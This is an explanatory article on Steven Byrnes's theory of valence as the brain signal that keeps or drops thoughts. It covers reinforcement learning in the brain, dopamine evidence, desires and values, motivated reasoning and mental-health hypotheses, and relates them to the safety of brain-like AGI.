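# Steven Byrnes's theory of valence and its use for steering brain-like AGI

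## What valence is and how the brain computes it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, theorizes that a single brain signal, which he calls valence, determines whether the brain keeps a thought or drops it. When valence is positive, the current thought persists and can lead to action, so a person who thinks of opening a window may get up and open it. When valence is negative, the brain replaces the thought with another, picked partly at random, and the person stays put.

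Byrnes set out the theory in five blog posts in December 2023, starting with *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*. Valence was not yet a separate project at the end of 2022. He planned then to keep looking for the brain circuits behind human social instincts, and he reported progress in fixing his general picture of reinforcement learning in the brain, which includes valence.

That work was motivated by a question about brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical future AI whose learning algorithm resembles the one the human brain uses within a lifetime. In *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished*, a 2022 summary, Byrnes argued that the safety-relevant parts of such a system would have much in common with actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, a known family of algorithms. If he is right, explaining why people want things also partly explains what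 such an AI would want.

### Reinforcement learning with a model and a critic

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to receive more. The reward function is the rule that determines those rewards. A programmer writes the reward function for a video-game-playing agent, perhaps giving it one point per coin. According to *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), evolution supplied the brain's reward function as innate drives. These are genetically specified circuits, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, that mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

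A value function, by contrast, estimates how good a situation is, including its likely consequences. The agent learns this estimate from past rewards. Suppose a rat gets a reward only when it reaches the cheese at the end of a maze. The last corridor gives no reward, but it has high value to a rat that knows the maze because it leads to the cheese. Barto, Sutton and Watkins described the underlying difficulty in 1989: the results of a decision may arrive after an unpredictable delay, and a good strategy has to account for late results as well as early ones.

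In an actor-critic system, the actor proposes what to do and the critic, another name for the value function, scores the proposal. A model-based system also learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to decide. Byrnes applies these labels to the brain loosely and does not claim that it runs any published algorithm. For example, a child who expects a ball to bounce has a model. She corrects the model when the ball doesn't bounce, and uses it to decide when she buys a different ball. If she drops the ball on her foot and doesn't do it again, she has learned from reinforcement.

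One reader of the series objected that people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected cannot have a single model. Byrnes replied that by a model he means anything that makes predictions and learns from its errors, even if it sometimes contradicts itself. This answers the objection, but with so broad a definition, the claim that "the brain does model-based reinforcement learning" commits him to little. His more substantive claims assign the parts of this system to brain regions. The cortex holds the world-model, which produces thoughts (Byrnes also calls it the Thought Generator). The striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, learns the critic's estimates. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives and issue the final signal.

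### From a thought to an action

A "thought" here is whatever the world-model has active at a given moment, including plans, perceptions, memories and the object of attention. The senses and general knowledge limit which thoughts are possible. For example, someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar but cannot sincerely think that it is happening now.

In the window example, the world-model produces the thought "I could open the window right now". Other circuits assess it and produce one number, the valence. If the valence is clearly positive, the thought grows stronger, and because it contains an immediate plan of movement, the brain sends the commands to the muscles. If the thought were one step in a sequence, such as a line of a song, the next step would follow. If the valence is clearly negative, the thought fades and the world-model produces another, which is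 assessed in the same way.

People therefore compare options largely in sequence. A person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café, and drops the worse idea. Byrnes thinks the cortex has to work this way because each of these thoughts is a pattern across much of the same tissue, so two at once would interfere. Some animal evidence fits this. Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from the hippocampus of rats that had paused at a fork in a maze, and found activity representing positions ahead of the rat, first down one arm and then down the other.

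Byrnes compares the mechanism to the way some bacteria swim. A bacterium "runs" in a straight line and occasionally "tumbles" into a random new direction. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving and more often when they are getting worse, so on average it ends up somewhere better without planning a route. Similarly, positive valence makes the brain keep a plan, and negative valence makes it drop the plan and try another. Byrnes guesses that human valence descends from a similar control signal in worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago, though the rest of his theory doesn't depend on this. Unlike a bacterium, which abandons its whole heading when it tumbles, the brain can often discard the bad part of a thought and keep the good part. Byrnes uses this ability in his account of brainstorming.

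It follows from the mechanism that valence belongs to thoughts and not to actions. Someone with mixed feelings about the gym may find "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" attractive and "I will go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" unattractive. The action is the same in both cases. There is no such thing as the valence of going to the gym, only the valence of each way of thinking about it, and what the person does depends on which thought is active when the moment comes. (Byrnes does speak of the valence of concepts such as "religion", by which he means what they contribute to the thoughts that contain them.)

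In Byrnes's theory, the brain also feeds a copy of the valence signal back to the world-model in the cortex as a sensation, much as it does with heart rate or temperature, and the cortex learns to predict it. People can then imagine a valence that they do not currently have. Byrnes compares this to vision, where anyone can picture a purple tree outside the window while their eyes report something else. Similarly, a person who says "I would be so incredibly angry" shows the pulse and flushed face of someone who is only slightly angry. A thought with negative real valence tends to end, but a person can entertain a thought with negative imagined valence, such as a picture of themselves feeling reluctant, for a long time. Imagined valence can still affect real valence, because the imagined feeling is part of the thought that the brain assesses.

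A commenter on *[Valence series] 3. Valence and Beliefs* doubted that this feedback exists. The commenter argued that the brain can observe its own past thoughts and could sort them into good and bad without a separate sensory copy of valence. The commenter added that a control signal that is also an input might behave unpredictably, as amplifiers with feedback can. The objection doesn't affect the main claim, because valence could determine which thoughts are kept or discarded whether or not anyone felt it.

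### How the brain sets the signal

The brain computes valence from innate drives and from the critic's learned guess. When a thirsty person has water on the tongue, the brainstem receives the taste and the state of thirst, so it can issue a positive signal whatever the person had learned to expect. Byrnes calls this extreme "override mode". In the opposite extreme, "defer-to-predictor mode", the signal follows the critic's guess because the innate drives have almost no direct evidence, as when someone judges whether a step in a mathematics problem is promising. He expects the brain to take a weighted average of the two most of the time.

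Byrnes therefore calls valence a mixture of the textbook reward function and value function. It acts like a reward when a stubbed toe makes it negative, and like a value when a hungry person likes the idea of walking to get candy, even though the walk itself has no appeal.

The learned guess has to come from somewhere, and the standard method for learning one is temporal-difference learning. It moves the value of one state towards the reward received plus the value of the state that follows:

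V(X) ← V(X) + α[r + γV(Y) − V(X)]

X is the earlier state, Y is the next, r is the reward received between them, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner expected and what it now has reason to expect. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the learner corrects after a single experience.

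As an invented example, let X be the thought of setting out for a new café and Y the thought you have when you smell the coffee at its door. Initially, V(X) = 0 and V(Y) = 4. Let α = 0.25 and γ = 1, with no reward between the two thoughts, so r = 0. After one trip, V(X) becomes 0 + 0.25 × (4 − 0) = 1, and after a second it becomes 1 + 0.25 × (4 − 1) = 1.75. With further trips V(X) approaches 4, so setting out becomes nearly as attractive as arriving.

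Byrnes claims only that the brain's learning is related to this rule. According to *[Valence series] Appendix A*, learning in defer-to-predictor mode is the special case with no reward and no discounting, as in the café example. In override mode, the brain does ordinary supervised learning, moving the guess towards the innate signal, which serves as the correct answer. He adds that the brain must be able to suspend the update. For example, if a phone alarm reminds someone of an appointment while they are considering taking a square root, the thought of the appointment is no evidence about the square root, and learning from it would do harm.

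Byrnes departs further from the textbook definition of value, which is the expected sum of all future rewards, usually with later ones discounted. He thinks the brain is guessing something closer to the next override, whenever it comes. His evidence is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. This is suggestive at best, and he allows that the textbook version could produce the same result with a more complicated reward function.

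Temporal-difference learning also has a known weakness: value moves back only one time step per experience. At a third of a second per step, nobody could learn to plan a holiday a month ahead this way. Byrnes answers that thoughts last longer than time steps. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active from the bus ride to the first bite, so one good lunch can be enough to make the whole trip attractive.

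An experiment with rats shows why Byrnes's theory lets innate drives overrule learning. Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats salt-deprived, which they had never been before. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, before they had tasted the salt again. The lever's stored value alone would have kept them away. Byrnes proposes that the brain has many learned predictors besides the critic, each for a specific bodily event, and that one of them sent a prediction of salt to an innate circuit that drives rats to seek salt when they are deprived of it.

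Those extra predictors also help answer an objection that Byrnes often hears. A reader of the appendix asked how a circuit fixed by the genes could respond to an email from a close friend or the successful end of a research project. Byrnes replied that the circuit is innate but receives dozens to hundreds of learned predictions, which depend on a person's history and current thoughts. He added a note to the appendix in April 2026 to make this clearer. His reply explains how such a response is possible, but it does not identify the circuit for friendship, and Byrnes says he does not yet know the mechanisms of most social instincts.

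### Wanting and liking

Valence in this sense differs from pleasure. A cold person who goes upstairs for a sweater may dislike every step, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" must have positive valence, because otherwise they would stop climbing. When someone is enjoying a massage, the thought that persists also has positive valence, but it is a thought of staying where they are.

Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between "wanting" and "liking", chiefly because of work by Kent Berridge, Morten Kringelbach and their colleagues. Byrnes's valence is close to wanting. In a central experiment, Berridge and Robinson (1998) destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of the rat forebrain. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without artificial feeding. But when the researchers put sugar water into their mouths, they still made the licking movements that rats make at pleasant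 tastes. Liking seems to depend more on opioids and related chemicals in a few small "hotspots" in the brain.

Appendix A distinguishes pleasure from valence by defining pleasure as roughly the contribution that the innate circuits make to the weighted average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stairs contribute −2, the learned guess about the sweater is +4, and the two have equal weight. Valence is then +1, so the person climbs the stairs while disliking it, which is how the model produces wanting without liking. Byrnes is less sure of this part than of the rest. When he wrote it, he estimated perhaps a 30% chance that he would come to see it as importantly wrong within a year or two.

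### The dopamine evidence

The best-known evidence that the brain has anything like a critic comes from recordings of dopamine neurons. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) reviewed experiments in which monkeys received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice came. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or sound signaled the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the signal instead, and their firing didn't change when the juice came. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dipped at the moment it was due. The prediction error in the temporal-difference rule follows the same pattern.

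A prediction error does not obviously behave like valence, because it vanishes when events go as expected, while valence has to stay positive for as long as a thought is to continue, such as during a thirty-second climb up the stairs. Byrnes has said that in very simple animals valence is literally the combined firing of a population of dopamine neurons, and that in mammals this is still nearly true but needs many caveats. He has also left open whether dopamine carries the teaching signal for the critic or the error derived from it. Seth Herd, who spent a research career on dopamine and higher cognition, wrote in response to the series that he had reached the same hypothesis. He found it consistent with a vast range of results, but wrote that the evidence "isn't adequate to firmly establish that dopamine signals valence".

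Researchers disagree about whether dopamine signals prediction errors. Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured dopamine release in mice and argued that it fits a different kind of learning, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find what caused it. Other researchers have found dopamine neurons that burst when something unpleasant happens. Byrnes's theory can accommodate these neurons, since their bursts may train a predictor of freezing or of stress hormones instead of the critic. He reports that most of the regions they serve fit this explanation. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that a burst can signify different things in different places, so the theory will be hard to refute with recordings of dopamine neurons alone.

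### One signal or several

Byrnes says it should seem almost a tautology that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. Anyone who offers a counterexample, such as making a dreaded phone call, has overlooked a motive, such as getting it over with, curiosity, or the wish to be a certain sort of person. That motive made the whole thought positive. Stated this way, the claim can't be false, so it isn't evidence for the theory. Byrnes also claims that actual neurons carry a single signal with all the effects he lists, and that claim could be false. A reader asked whether valence might be only a summary of competition among thoughts, as fitness is a summary of reproductive success, or something spread across many brain systems. Byrnes rejected both and said he meant spikes travelling along specific, known nerve fibres.

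Byrnes's theory is harder to test because researchers use the word "valence" in different ways. Colombetti, in *Appraising Valence*, found that emotion researchers use it for the positive or negative character of both whole emotions and their separate aspects, and confuse the two. Philosophers who study valence mostly mean the pleasant or unpleasant side of experience. Some of them hold that it is a command, "more of this" or "less of this". Emotion Researcher's *Valence* raises a difficulty for the version in which the command concerns things in the world. Hunger may always demand more food, but it is not always unpleasant, so the demand cannot be what makes hunger unpleasant. Byrnes avoids this difficulty by separating motivation from pleasure from the start.

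Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, defends the other main view, that valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism and influences action indirectly, by informing decisions. Much of his disagreement with Byrnes is verbal, since what Carruthers calls valence is closer to what Byrnes calls pleasure, but some of it is substantive. Carruthers cites evidence that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, and concludes that the two do not lie on a single scale with a midpoint. He also holds that emotions set off some movements, such as recoiling from a bear, independently of valence. Byrnes accepts that the brain computes good and bad separately in places, but thinks that most of these pathways merge later, with negative subtracted from positive. A neuron with a steady resting rate could carry the result by firing faster for good and slower for bad.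 Whether the pathways merge is an anatomical question that neither Carruthers nor Byrnes settles. The neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav leans the same way as Byrnes on a related question. Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026) describes a talk in which he argued that the brain most likely has one objective function rather than several.

An example that Carruthers uses against other philosophers is also awkward for Byrnes. People stare at a gruesome accident even though the sight is horrible, when a "less of this" signal should make them look away. Anxious rumination is similar, because the thought stays even though it is unwelcome. Byrnes attributes such cases to involuntary attention, a separate mechanism that can hold a thought in place against its valence, as happens with an itch. This is plausible for itches and pain, but one otherwise sympathetic commenter on his later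 work found worry the biggest missing piece, because worried thoughts seem to be drawn towards bad outcomes even when the person has no idea how to prevent them.

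## How valence produces desires and values

According to *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, every desire, preference and value in the brain is made of valence. Byrnes compares this to saying that bacteria are made of atoms. Knowing that is necessary for understanding bacteria, but it leaves most of the biology still to learn.

### From an imagined future to an action

Suppose someone imagines eating a sandwich for dinner, and the thought has positive valence. The thought includes no movement, so nothing happens yet. The person may then think, "I'm going to walk to Saul's and eat a sandwich there". This thought contains the idea of the sandwich, so it will probably have positive valence too. It also contains an immediate plan, so the person stands up and starts walking.

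Planning to avoid a bad future is harder to explain, because negative valence should make the brain drop the thought of that future instead of working out how to prevent it. Byrnes agrees that this often happens, and that people think too little about how their plans might fail. One way around the problem is to picture the opposite outcome. Someone who hates the thought of losing a war probably likes the thought of winning it, and can plan while thinking about winning.

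These are all snap judgments, which people often revise. Byrnes thinks careful deliberation is a series of further thoughts, each with its own snap judgment.

### A thought as a weighted average

The sandwich example assumes that a thought gets its valence from its parts. Byrnes proposes a simple model in which the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the valence of one part of the thought and wᵢ is that part's share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1. For instance, the thought of a teddy bear on your bed combines your feelings about that bear, about teddy bears in general and about fuzzy things.

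The model explains the mixed feelings about the gym described earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a New Year's resolution has valence +3 and the loud, cold gym has valence −4. If the resolution gets 80% of the attention and the noise and cold get 20%, the valence of going is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−4) = +1.6, and the person goes. If the shares are reversed, the valence is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2.6, and the person stays at home. The person goes if the resolution gets more than four sevenths (about 57%) of the attention.

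If the person keeps switching between the two aspects, Byrnes also expects temporal-difference learning to pull their valences together, making the resolution less attractive and the cold less unpleasant. With the learning rate of 0.25 from the café example, a single switch from the resolution to the cold would lower the resolution's valence from +3 to 3 + 0.25 × (−4 − 3) = 1.25.

Byrnes himself raises an obvious objection to the weighted average. The more someone hates a militant group, the more they like the idea of fighting it. Under a weighted average, they should like the idea less, because lowering the value of any part lowers the average. Phrases such as "X is false" and "X is about to end" pose the same problem.

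Byrnes originally replied that such phrases form concepts of their own. "The group as the object of my righteous indignation" can have positive valence even if "the group" has negative valence. One commenter called this an after-the-fact repair and said Byrnes had given no reason to expect that a suitable set of concepts would always exist. Another suggested that the brain learns how the valence of "I will fight X" depends on feelings about X, without needing a sum.

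Byrnes's reply also makes the model untestable as it stands. If any awkward phrase can count as a single concept, every thought can be treated as a "sum" with one term, and no observation could contradict the formula. Testing it would require a way to identify a person's concepts without looking at the valences.

In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote this part of the post to say that only the critic's learned guess is roughly linear, and that innate drives can override that guess. On this view, people enjoy imagining an enemy's defeat because an innate social drive responds to it. Someone who thinks about avoiding traffic may just be picturing clear roads, or may be alternating between anxiety and relief. This version is easier to test, because a clear failure of linearity with no innate drive involved would count against it. But no complete list of innate drives exists, so Byrnes could attribute a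 failure to an undiscovered one.

Byrnes says he doesn't know all the missing details and wouldn't publish them if he did, because they would help people build AGI much more than they would help make it safe. He told a commenter that he would discuss the matter freely once somebody else had published a correct model. He also said that little else in the series depends on linearity, apart from his account of brainstorming, which probably needs only a weaker form of it.

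### Liking a broad concept

If concepts have valence, a person can like or dislike something as broad as "religion". The goodness or badness then seems to belong to religion itself, which Byrnes considers an illusion. For example, someone who likes the moon gets a pleasant impression every time they think of it, so the pleasantness seems to be a property of the moon. In fact, their brain has learned to raise the valence of any thought that includes the moon.

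He describes such a valence as a learned rule of thumb. For someone who likes religion, the rule is roughly that the more a plan or a possible future involves religion, the better it probably is. The rule applies to the whole category rather than to anything specific, and it can't be reliable, because "religion" covers everything from ancient Shinto rituals to a Pope-themed trinket from a Vatican gift shop. A person with strong feelings about the whole category will either misjudge some of the things in it or redefine it to fit those feelings, for example by insisting that some cruel practice "is not really religion".

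Byrnes uses this idea to explain a kind of argument that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described in *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014). Alexander pointed out that most people can say at once whether they are pro-Israel or pro-Palestine, although the question isn't about a fact, a moral principle or a policy. He imagined the debate as a game in which one player associates Israel with good things, such as democracy, and the other with bad things, such as the killing of protesters. The winner gains an advantage in every later argument about facts, morals or policy, because the audience now wants to agree.

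In Byrnes's terms, the players disagree about whether to adopt the rule "the more a plan involves Israel, the better". The first player cites cases where the rule matches the listener's other preferences, so the listener relies on it more. The second player cites cases where it gives answers the listener finds terrible.

As evidence, Alexander wrote that in one experiment, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his team hypnotized people to feel disgust at the word "often", and that the subjects then invented plausible arguments against policies whose descriptions included it. He also wrote that most Americans opposed Obamacare but supported each of its components when nobody used the name. Both examples suggest that feelings about a word can affect judgments about proposals, but they don't show that the brain computes anything like a weighted average.

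Liking or disliking broad concepts is still useful, because the brain needs some way to evaluate plans it has never met before. Byrnes says it would have none without such rules of thumb. He recommends asking about specifics, such as whether "communism" means Stalin's, Deng's or that of a small band of hunter-gatherers. He and a friend mostly agree about economic policy, although one likes "capitalism" and the other dislikes it. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and the two disagreements largely cancel out.

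### Unwelcome desires and professed values

People also have feelings about their own desires. When a smoker wants to quit, the thought of a cigarette sometimes still has strongly positive valence, and then the smoker lights one. But the smoker also notices that this urge prevents them from quitting, so the thought "I have an urge to smoke" acquires negative valence. The desire to smoke is then ego-dystonic, meaning the smoker would rather not have it. Desires that a person is glad to have, such as an inclination to be honest, are ego-syntonic.

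Whether the smoker has a cigarette depends on what they are paying attention to. They smoke when they think about its taste and feel, because that thought has positive valence, but not when they picture themselves from the outside as a person giving in to an addiction, because that thought has negative valence. They will probably have both kinds of thought at different times, so they may refuse a cigarette in the morning and smoke one in the evening.

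This also explains why people sincerely profess values that they don't live by. When the smoker says "I'm going to quit", the thought of saying those words must have positive valence. Speaking involves imagining how the listener will react, so much of the smoker's attention goes to self-image. The cravings that quitting will bring are far off, so they get little attention. The smoker can therefore be sincere and still smoke later, when the cravings get more attention.

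Byrnes therefore defines a person's values as whatever they say when someone asks what their values are, with rare exceptions such as deliberate trolling. A man may say he values being a good friend and still be a bad friend. If the value is real, Byrnes expects him to feel bad about this, deny it, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. If he does none of these, he was lying or confused about his values. Byrnes admits that what counts as a value is mostly a question of definition. An economist who inferred values from choices would say that a smoker values smoking, but would still agree with Byrnes about how the smoker's brain works.

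### Moral reasoning without a fixed end point

Byrnes sees no deep division in the brain between "this is the right thing to do" and "I want to do this". People tend to call something moral when it is ego-syntonic and other people approve of it, although a mafioso may take pride in being immoral.

Someone working out what is right might imagine a child suffering, remind themselves not to rush to judgment, or wonder what their friends would think if they could read minds. Each of these thoughts has a valence. Some of the resulting preferences conflict, so the person thinks further, and their beliefs and desires change. An argument that doesn't connect with any existing valence won't persuade them. If you tell someone that their trousers must have an even number of belt loops because an odd number would be bad, they will only ask why it would be bad. The promise that a principle will bring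 justice to the oppressed is more persuasive because most people already find that idea attractive. Byrnes thinks this attraction ultimately comes from innate social drives.

Byrnes concludes that moral reflection may not have a single end point. A person who comes to like a new way of thinking will use it to judge everything afterwards, so where they end up may depend on what they happened to think about first, or they may cycle through the same views without settling. In mathematics, by contrast, a set of axioms determines which theorems can be proved, no matter who looks for them or in what order. Different people may also reach different moral conclusions, since the relative strengths of compassion and the desires for revenge and admiration vary from person to person.

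This would be a problem for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. It says that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would agree. Byrnes worries that many equally reasonable ways of making this precise could lead to importantly different results. He has the same concern about a "Long Reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible, because the outcome might depend on the rules of debate. He also suspects that moral change is closer to a random walk than to progress, and looks like progress because each generation judges the past by its own values.

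Byrnes has low confidence in these points, and some readers disagree. One commenter expected most people to converge at least on the broad outlines of morality, because much bad moral reasoning contradicts itself or rests on factual mistakes that better-informed people would not make. Another reader first praised Byrnes's argument and later decided that it counted against the proposal when applied to humanity as a whole, but not when applied to a single person. However, Byrnes's point about the order of thoughts also applies to a single person. His argument shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but how much people would actually converge is an empirical question, and he has no data on it.

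None of this makes Byrnes a nihilist in practice. The desire for justice and the desire to sit down are both made of valence, so the lack of a "true morality" would be no reason to prefer sitting down to pursuing justice. In his December 2025 review, *My AGI safety research*, he said he might return to the fundamentals of metaethics as part of his work on keeping an AI's desires good as it learns.

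### Liking and admiring people

In *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, which he rewrote in 2024, Byrnes proposed that Beth "likes / admires" Alice to the extent that the concept of Alice has positive valence in Beth's mind. His example is a teenage fan who meets her favourite singer and sincerely finds everything the singer says fascinating. He excludes cases such as a viewer who enjoys watching a television character as an object of ridicule but doesn't care what the character thinks.

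Byrnes also proposed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired, especially by people they like or admire. He believed this wish is innate because it appears early and reliably in life, its strength varies from person to person, and people generally can't stop caring what others think, even when it makes no practical difference. He granted that finding a wish in every culture doesn't prove it innate, since people everywhere could learn the same strategy from similar experience.

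In the 2024 version, Beth might copy Alice for two reasons. If Alice skateboards, Beth's good feelings about Alice could spread to skateboarding through temporal-difference learning. Beth might also expect Alice to like her more if she skateboarded too.

In May 2025 Byrnes decided that the first of these doesn't last. Suppose Beth is infatuated with Alice, so that an innate drive rewards her for thinking about Alice. Thinking about Alice skateboarding keeps leading to that reward, but thinking about herself skateboarding does not. With enough experience, Beth's brain will learn to tell the two thoughts apart, and the second will become neutral. Byrnes made another correction at the same time, to his claim that Beth would want Alice's admiration more if she liked Alice more. He now thinks this desire depends on how important Alice seems to Beth, as measured by the physical arousal Beth feels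 when they interact. In his December 2025 review, he called the change to the post "an important correction".

The first correction also affects the second post, which said that things that go together acquire similar valence. By the new reasoning, the similarity should be temporary whenever the brain can learn to tell those things apart. One commenter had used the original idea to explain why advertisers show attractive people eating tortilla chips on a beach. If the correction is right, the effect should fade as the customer gets used to eating the chips alone at home.

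Byrnes has since abandoned most of the post and said that very little of it was still worth reading. In May 2026 he replaced the drive to feel liked or admired with a broader one, Approval Reward, and withdrew two sections on self-esteem. In June he added that thinking about another person almost always triggers some innate reward, so the learned value of "Alice" may have little influence on how Beth feels about her.

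### Depression, mania and narcissism

In the last post in the series, *[Valence series] 5. “Valence Disorders” in Mental Health & Personality*, Byrnes asks what would happen if something distorted valence in general. Psychiatric Times' *Evaluative Disorders* had already proposed a similar idea, grouping several diagnoses together as disorders of evaluation. It describes a student with anorexia who wins a full scholarship to graduate school but can think only about an exam on which she just missed an A. Byrnes says he is far from an expert on mental health and that his own suggestions are speculative.

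Byrnes suggests that in depression the valence of almost every thought shifts downwards. When a depressed person thinks of getting out of bed, the brain immediately discards the idea. Only unusually attractive thoughts survive, such as scratching a very itchy bite. Concentration suffers too, because in his theory valence controls voluntary attention the same way it controls voluntary movement.

The gym example shows why everything would take so much effort. If depression subtracts 2 from every valence, the thought that came to +1.6 now comes to −0.4, and the person stays at home. To get a positive total, they must give the resolution more than about 86% of their attention, compared with 57% before. Byrnes thinks that by willpower, people mean this process of emphasizing everything good about a plan and ignoring everything bad until the thought of it is just attractive enough to act on.

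The hypothesis fits the loss of motivation well. It also fits the fact that depression can lift briefly after a night without sleep, which suggests that something reversible is involved, though not necessarily valence. Depressive rumination raises the same difficulty as anxious rumination, and Byrnes would again have to attribute it to involuntary attention. He is unsure whether the inability to feel pleasure is a cause or an effect of the negative shift.

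Mania would be the opposite. If almost every thought has positive valence, any plan that comes to mind seems excellent and the person acts on it, which would explain the impulsiveness, optimism and energy. But some patients have manic and depressive symptoms at the same time, such as racing thoughts together with despair, and a shift in valence in one direction can't produce both.

Many manic patients also have hallucinations or delusions, and Byrnes doesn't attribute these to valence. They also occur in schizophrenia and sometimes in depression, and their content is often not what the patient would want to believe. He thinks mania and psychosis both involve the dopamine system, so one chemical disturbance can cause both. This is reasonable, since a disease can have unrelated effects. However, it also lets him set aside any symptom that doesn't fit his theory, and he has not said in advance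 which symptoms a valence disorder must include.

His third hypothesis, proposed in 2023, was that people with narcissistic personality disorder have valences that are almost always extreme, either very positive or very negative. They would then see the same person as a saint at some times and as irredeemable at others, and would crave admiration. Byrnes withdrew this hypothesis in May 2026. He now suspects that the disorder begins with unusually strong physical arousal in response to other people's attention, such as eye contact.

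Clinicians usually explain the disorder in terms of self-esteem. In *Narcissistic Personality Disorder (NPD)*, Zimmerman writes that patients need praise because they have trouble regulating their self-esteem, and that they belittle others to feel superior. *A Cognitive-Behavioral Formulation of Narcissistic Self-Esteem Dysregulation* traces the problem to excessively high expectations, which make self-esteem brittle. Neither explanation requires a general change in valence.

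The experimental evidence is mixed. In a study described by PsyPost, Emmi Koskinen and her colleagues found that narcissistic people show heightened arousal when they talk about themselves, which fits Byrnes's new theory better than his old one. But *Tuned out, not drawn in* (Zhou, Angus and colleagues, 2026) reports that narcissism is associated with a weaker brain response to social rewards. The old theory predicts a stronger response, and so does the new one if arousal makes approval more rewarding. However, studies of narcissism as a personality trait may reveal little about the disorder. Byrnes notes that patients with the disorder score no higher than other people on a standard questionnaire for narcissism.

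## How valence distorts beliefs

Someone who opens an empty wallet believes that it is empty, however much they want cash. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes explains that the world-model learns from its prediction errors, not from rewards, so wanting something to be true shouldn't make anyone believe it.

People often believe what suits them. In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes bias how they think or gather evidence. Confirmation bias is the related tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

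### How desires select the evidence

According to Byrnes, the world-model can learn only from the data it gets, and desires influence which data it gets. Valence helps control where people look, what they read, whom they talk to and what they pay attention to. His example is someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. This person can't simply decide to believe it, but can search for news about violent socialists, read the first 50 stories and avoid thinking about how one-sided the search was. The world-model then learns from the stories in the ordinary way, and the resulting belief is sincere.

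Confirmation bias arises when the thought of being wrong is unpleasant. Someone who gives up a belief may lose the respect of friends or have to rethink everything connected with it. People know from experience that taking a good counterargument seriously sometimes leads to doubt. Because they anticipate this, the argument becomes unattractive before they have read it, and they do something else. They may wish they were more open-minded, but the reluctance still controls their attention.

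The same mechanism makes some kinds of brainstorming easier than others. Suppose someone wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how. They keep the end of the plan in mind ("and then the coconut will be open") and try out beginnings until one seems plausible. Under the weighted-average model, the attractive ending adds positive valence to every half-formed idea that includes it, so the person keeps looking for a way to start.

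Suppose an engineer asks how her own design might fail. She has to imagine it failing, which would mean embarrassment and a lot more work. In this invented example, that thought has valence −5 and gets 70% of her attention, while the thought "I am someone who checks" has valence +2 and gets 30%. The total is 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 2 = −2.9, so she drops the subject. Byrnes thinks this is why organizations often have a separate "red team" look for flaws. Its members want the plan to fail, so they find the work attractive.

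Byrnes recommends making it less painful to be wrong, for example by not building one's identity around one's opinions, and making checking more attractive, for example by spending time with people who admire it. If the engineer changes the two valences to −2 and +6, the total becomes 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 6 = +0.4, and she carries on. Either remedy alone would leave the total negative, at −0.8 if she only made failure less painful and −1.7 if she only made checking more attractive.

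People often pick up such habits without trying. Hardly anyone deceives themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. A false political belief rarely hurts the person who holds it so directly, so Byrnes expects more motivated reasoning about politics. Experiments suggest that this bias is hard to remove quickly, however. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) review studies in which people who had to argue for a randomly assigned position came to believe it, even when they could earn up to €100 for an unbiased judgment. This is compatible with Byrnes's view, since he thinks the umbrella habit develops over many experiences.

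The direction of the bias depends on what a person wants, which may not be success. A small child told to pick up a bowl may make a great show of being unable to, because she wants to prove the request was unreasonable. Byrnes thinks adults do this too but hide it better, even from themselves. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers can independently determine what someone wants, they can explain optimism by a wish to succeed and pessimism by a wish to fail.

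### Worry and involuntary attention

Worry seems to contradict this account. A parent whose child has missed a curfew may brainstorm towards a terrible ending, imagining an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample. He doesn't think the parent secretly wants the child to be in danger, except perhaps in rare cases, such as when the parent argued against the outing and wants to be proved right.

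Byrnes attributes unwelcome thoughts that persist to involuntary attention. He calls attention voluntary if valence controls it, even when the person would rather not have the desire behind it, and involuntary if anything else does, as with an itch. He thinks the itch signal reaches the brainstem, which acts directly on the pathways that control attention in the cortex. The brain still discards each unpleasant thought about the itch, but the next thought has to be about the itch too. He proposes that the bodily feeling of anxiety similarly limits thoughts to the feeling and its possible causes.

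This explains why the parent can't change the subject. It doesn't explain as well why the parent rejects a harmless explanation, such as a flat phone battery. That thought is also about the missing child, and it is much less unpleasant than the thought of a murder, so the brain should keep it. Byrnes could reply that a flat battery doesn't fit the feeling of alarm. But frightening thoughts probably help to keep anxiety going, unlike an itch, which has a cause outside the person's thoughts. He would therefore also need to explain what starts and ends the cycle.

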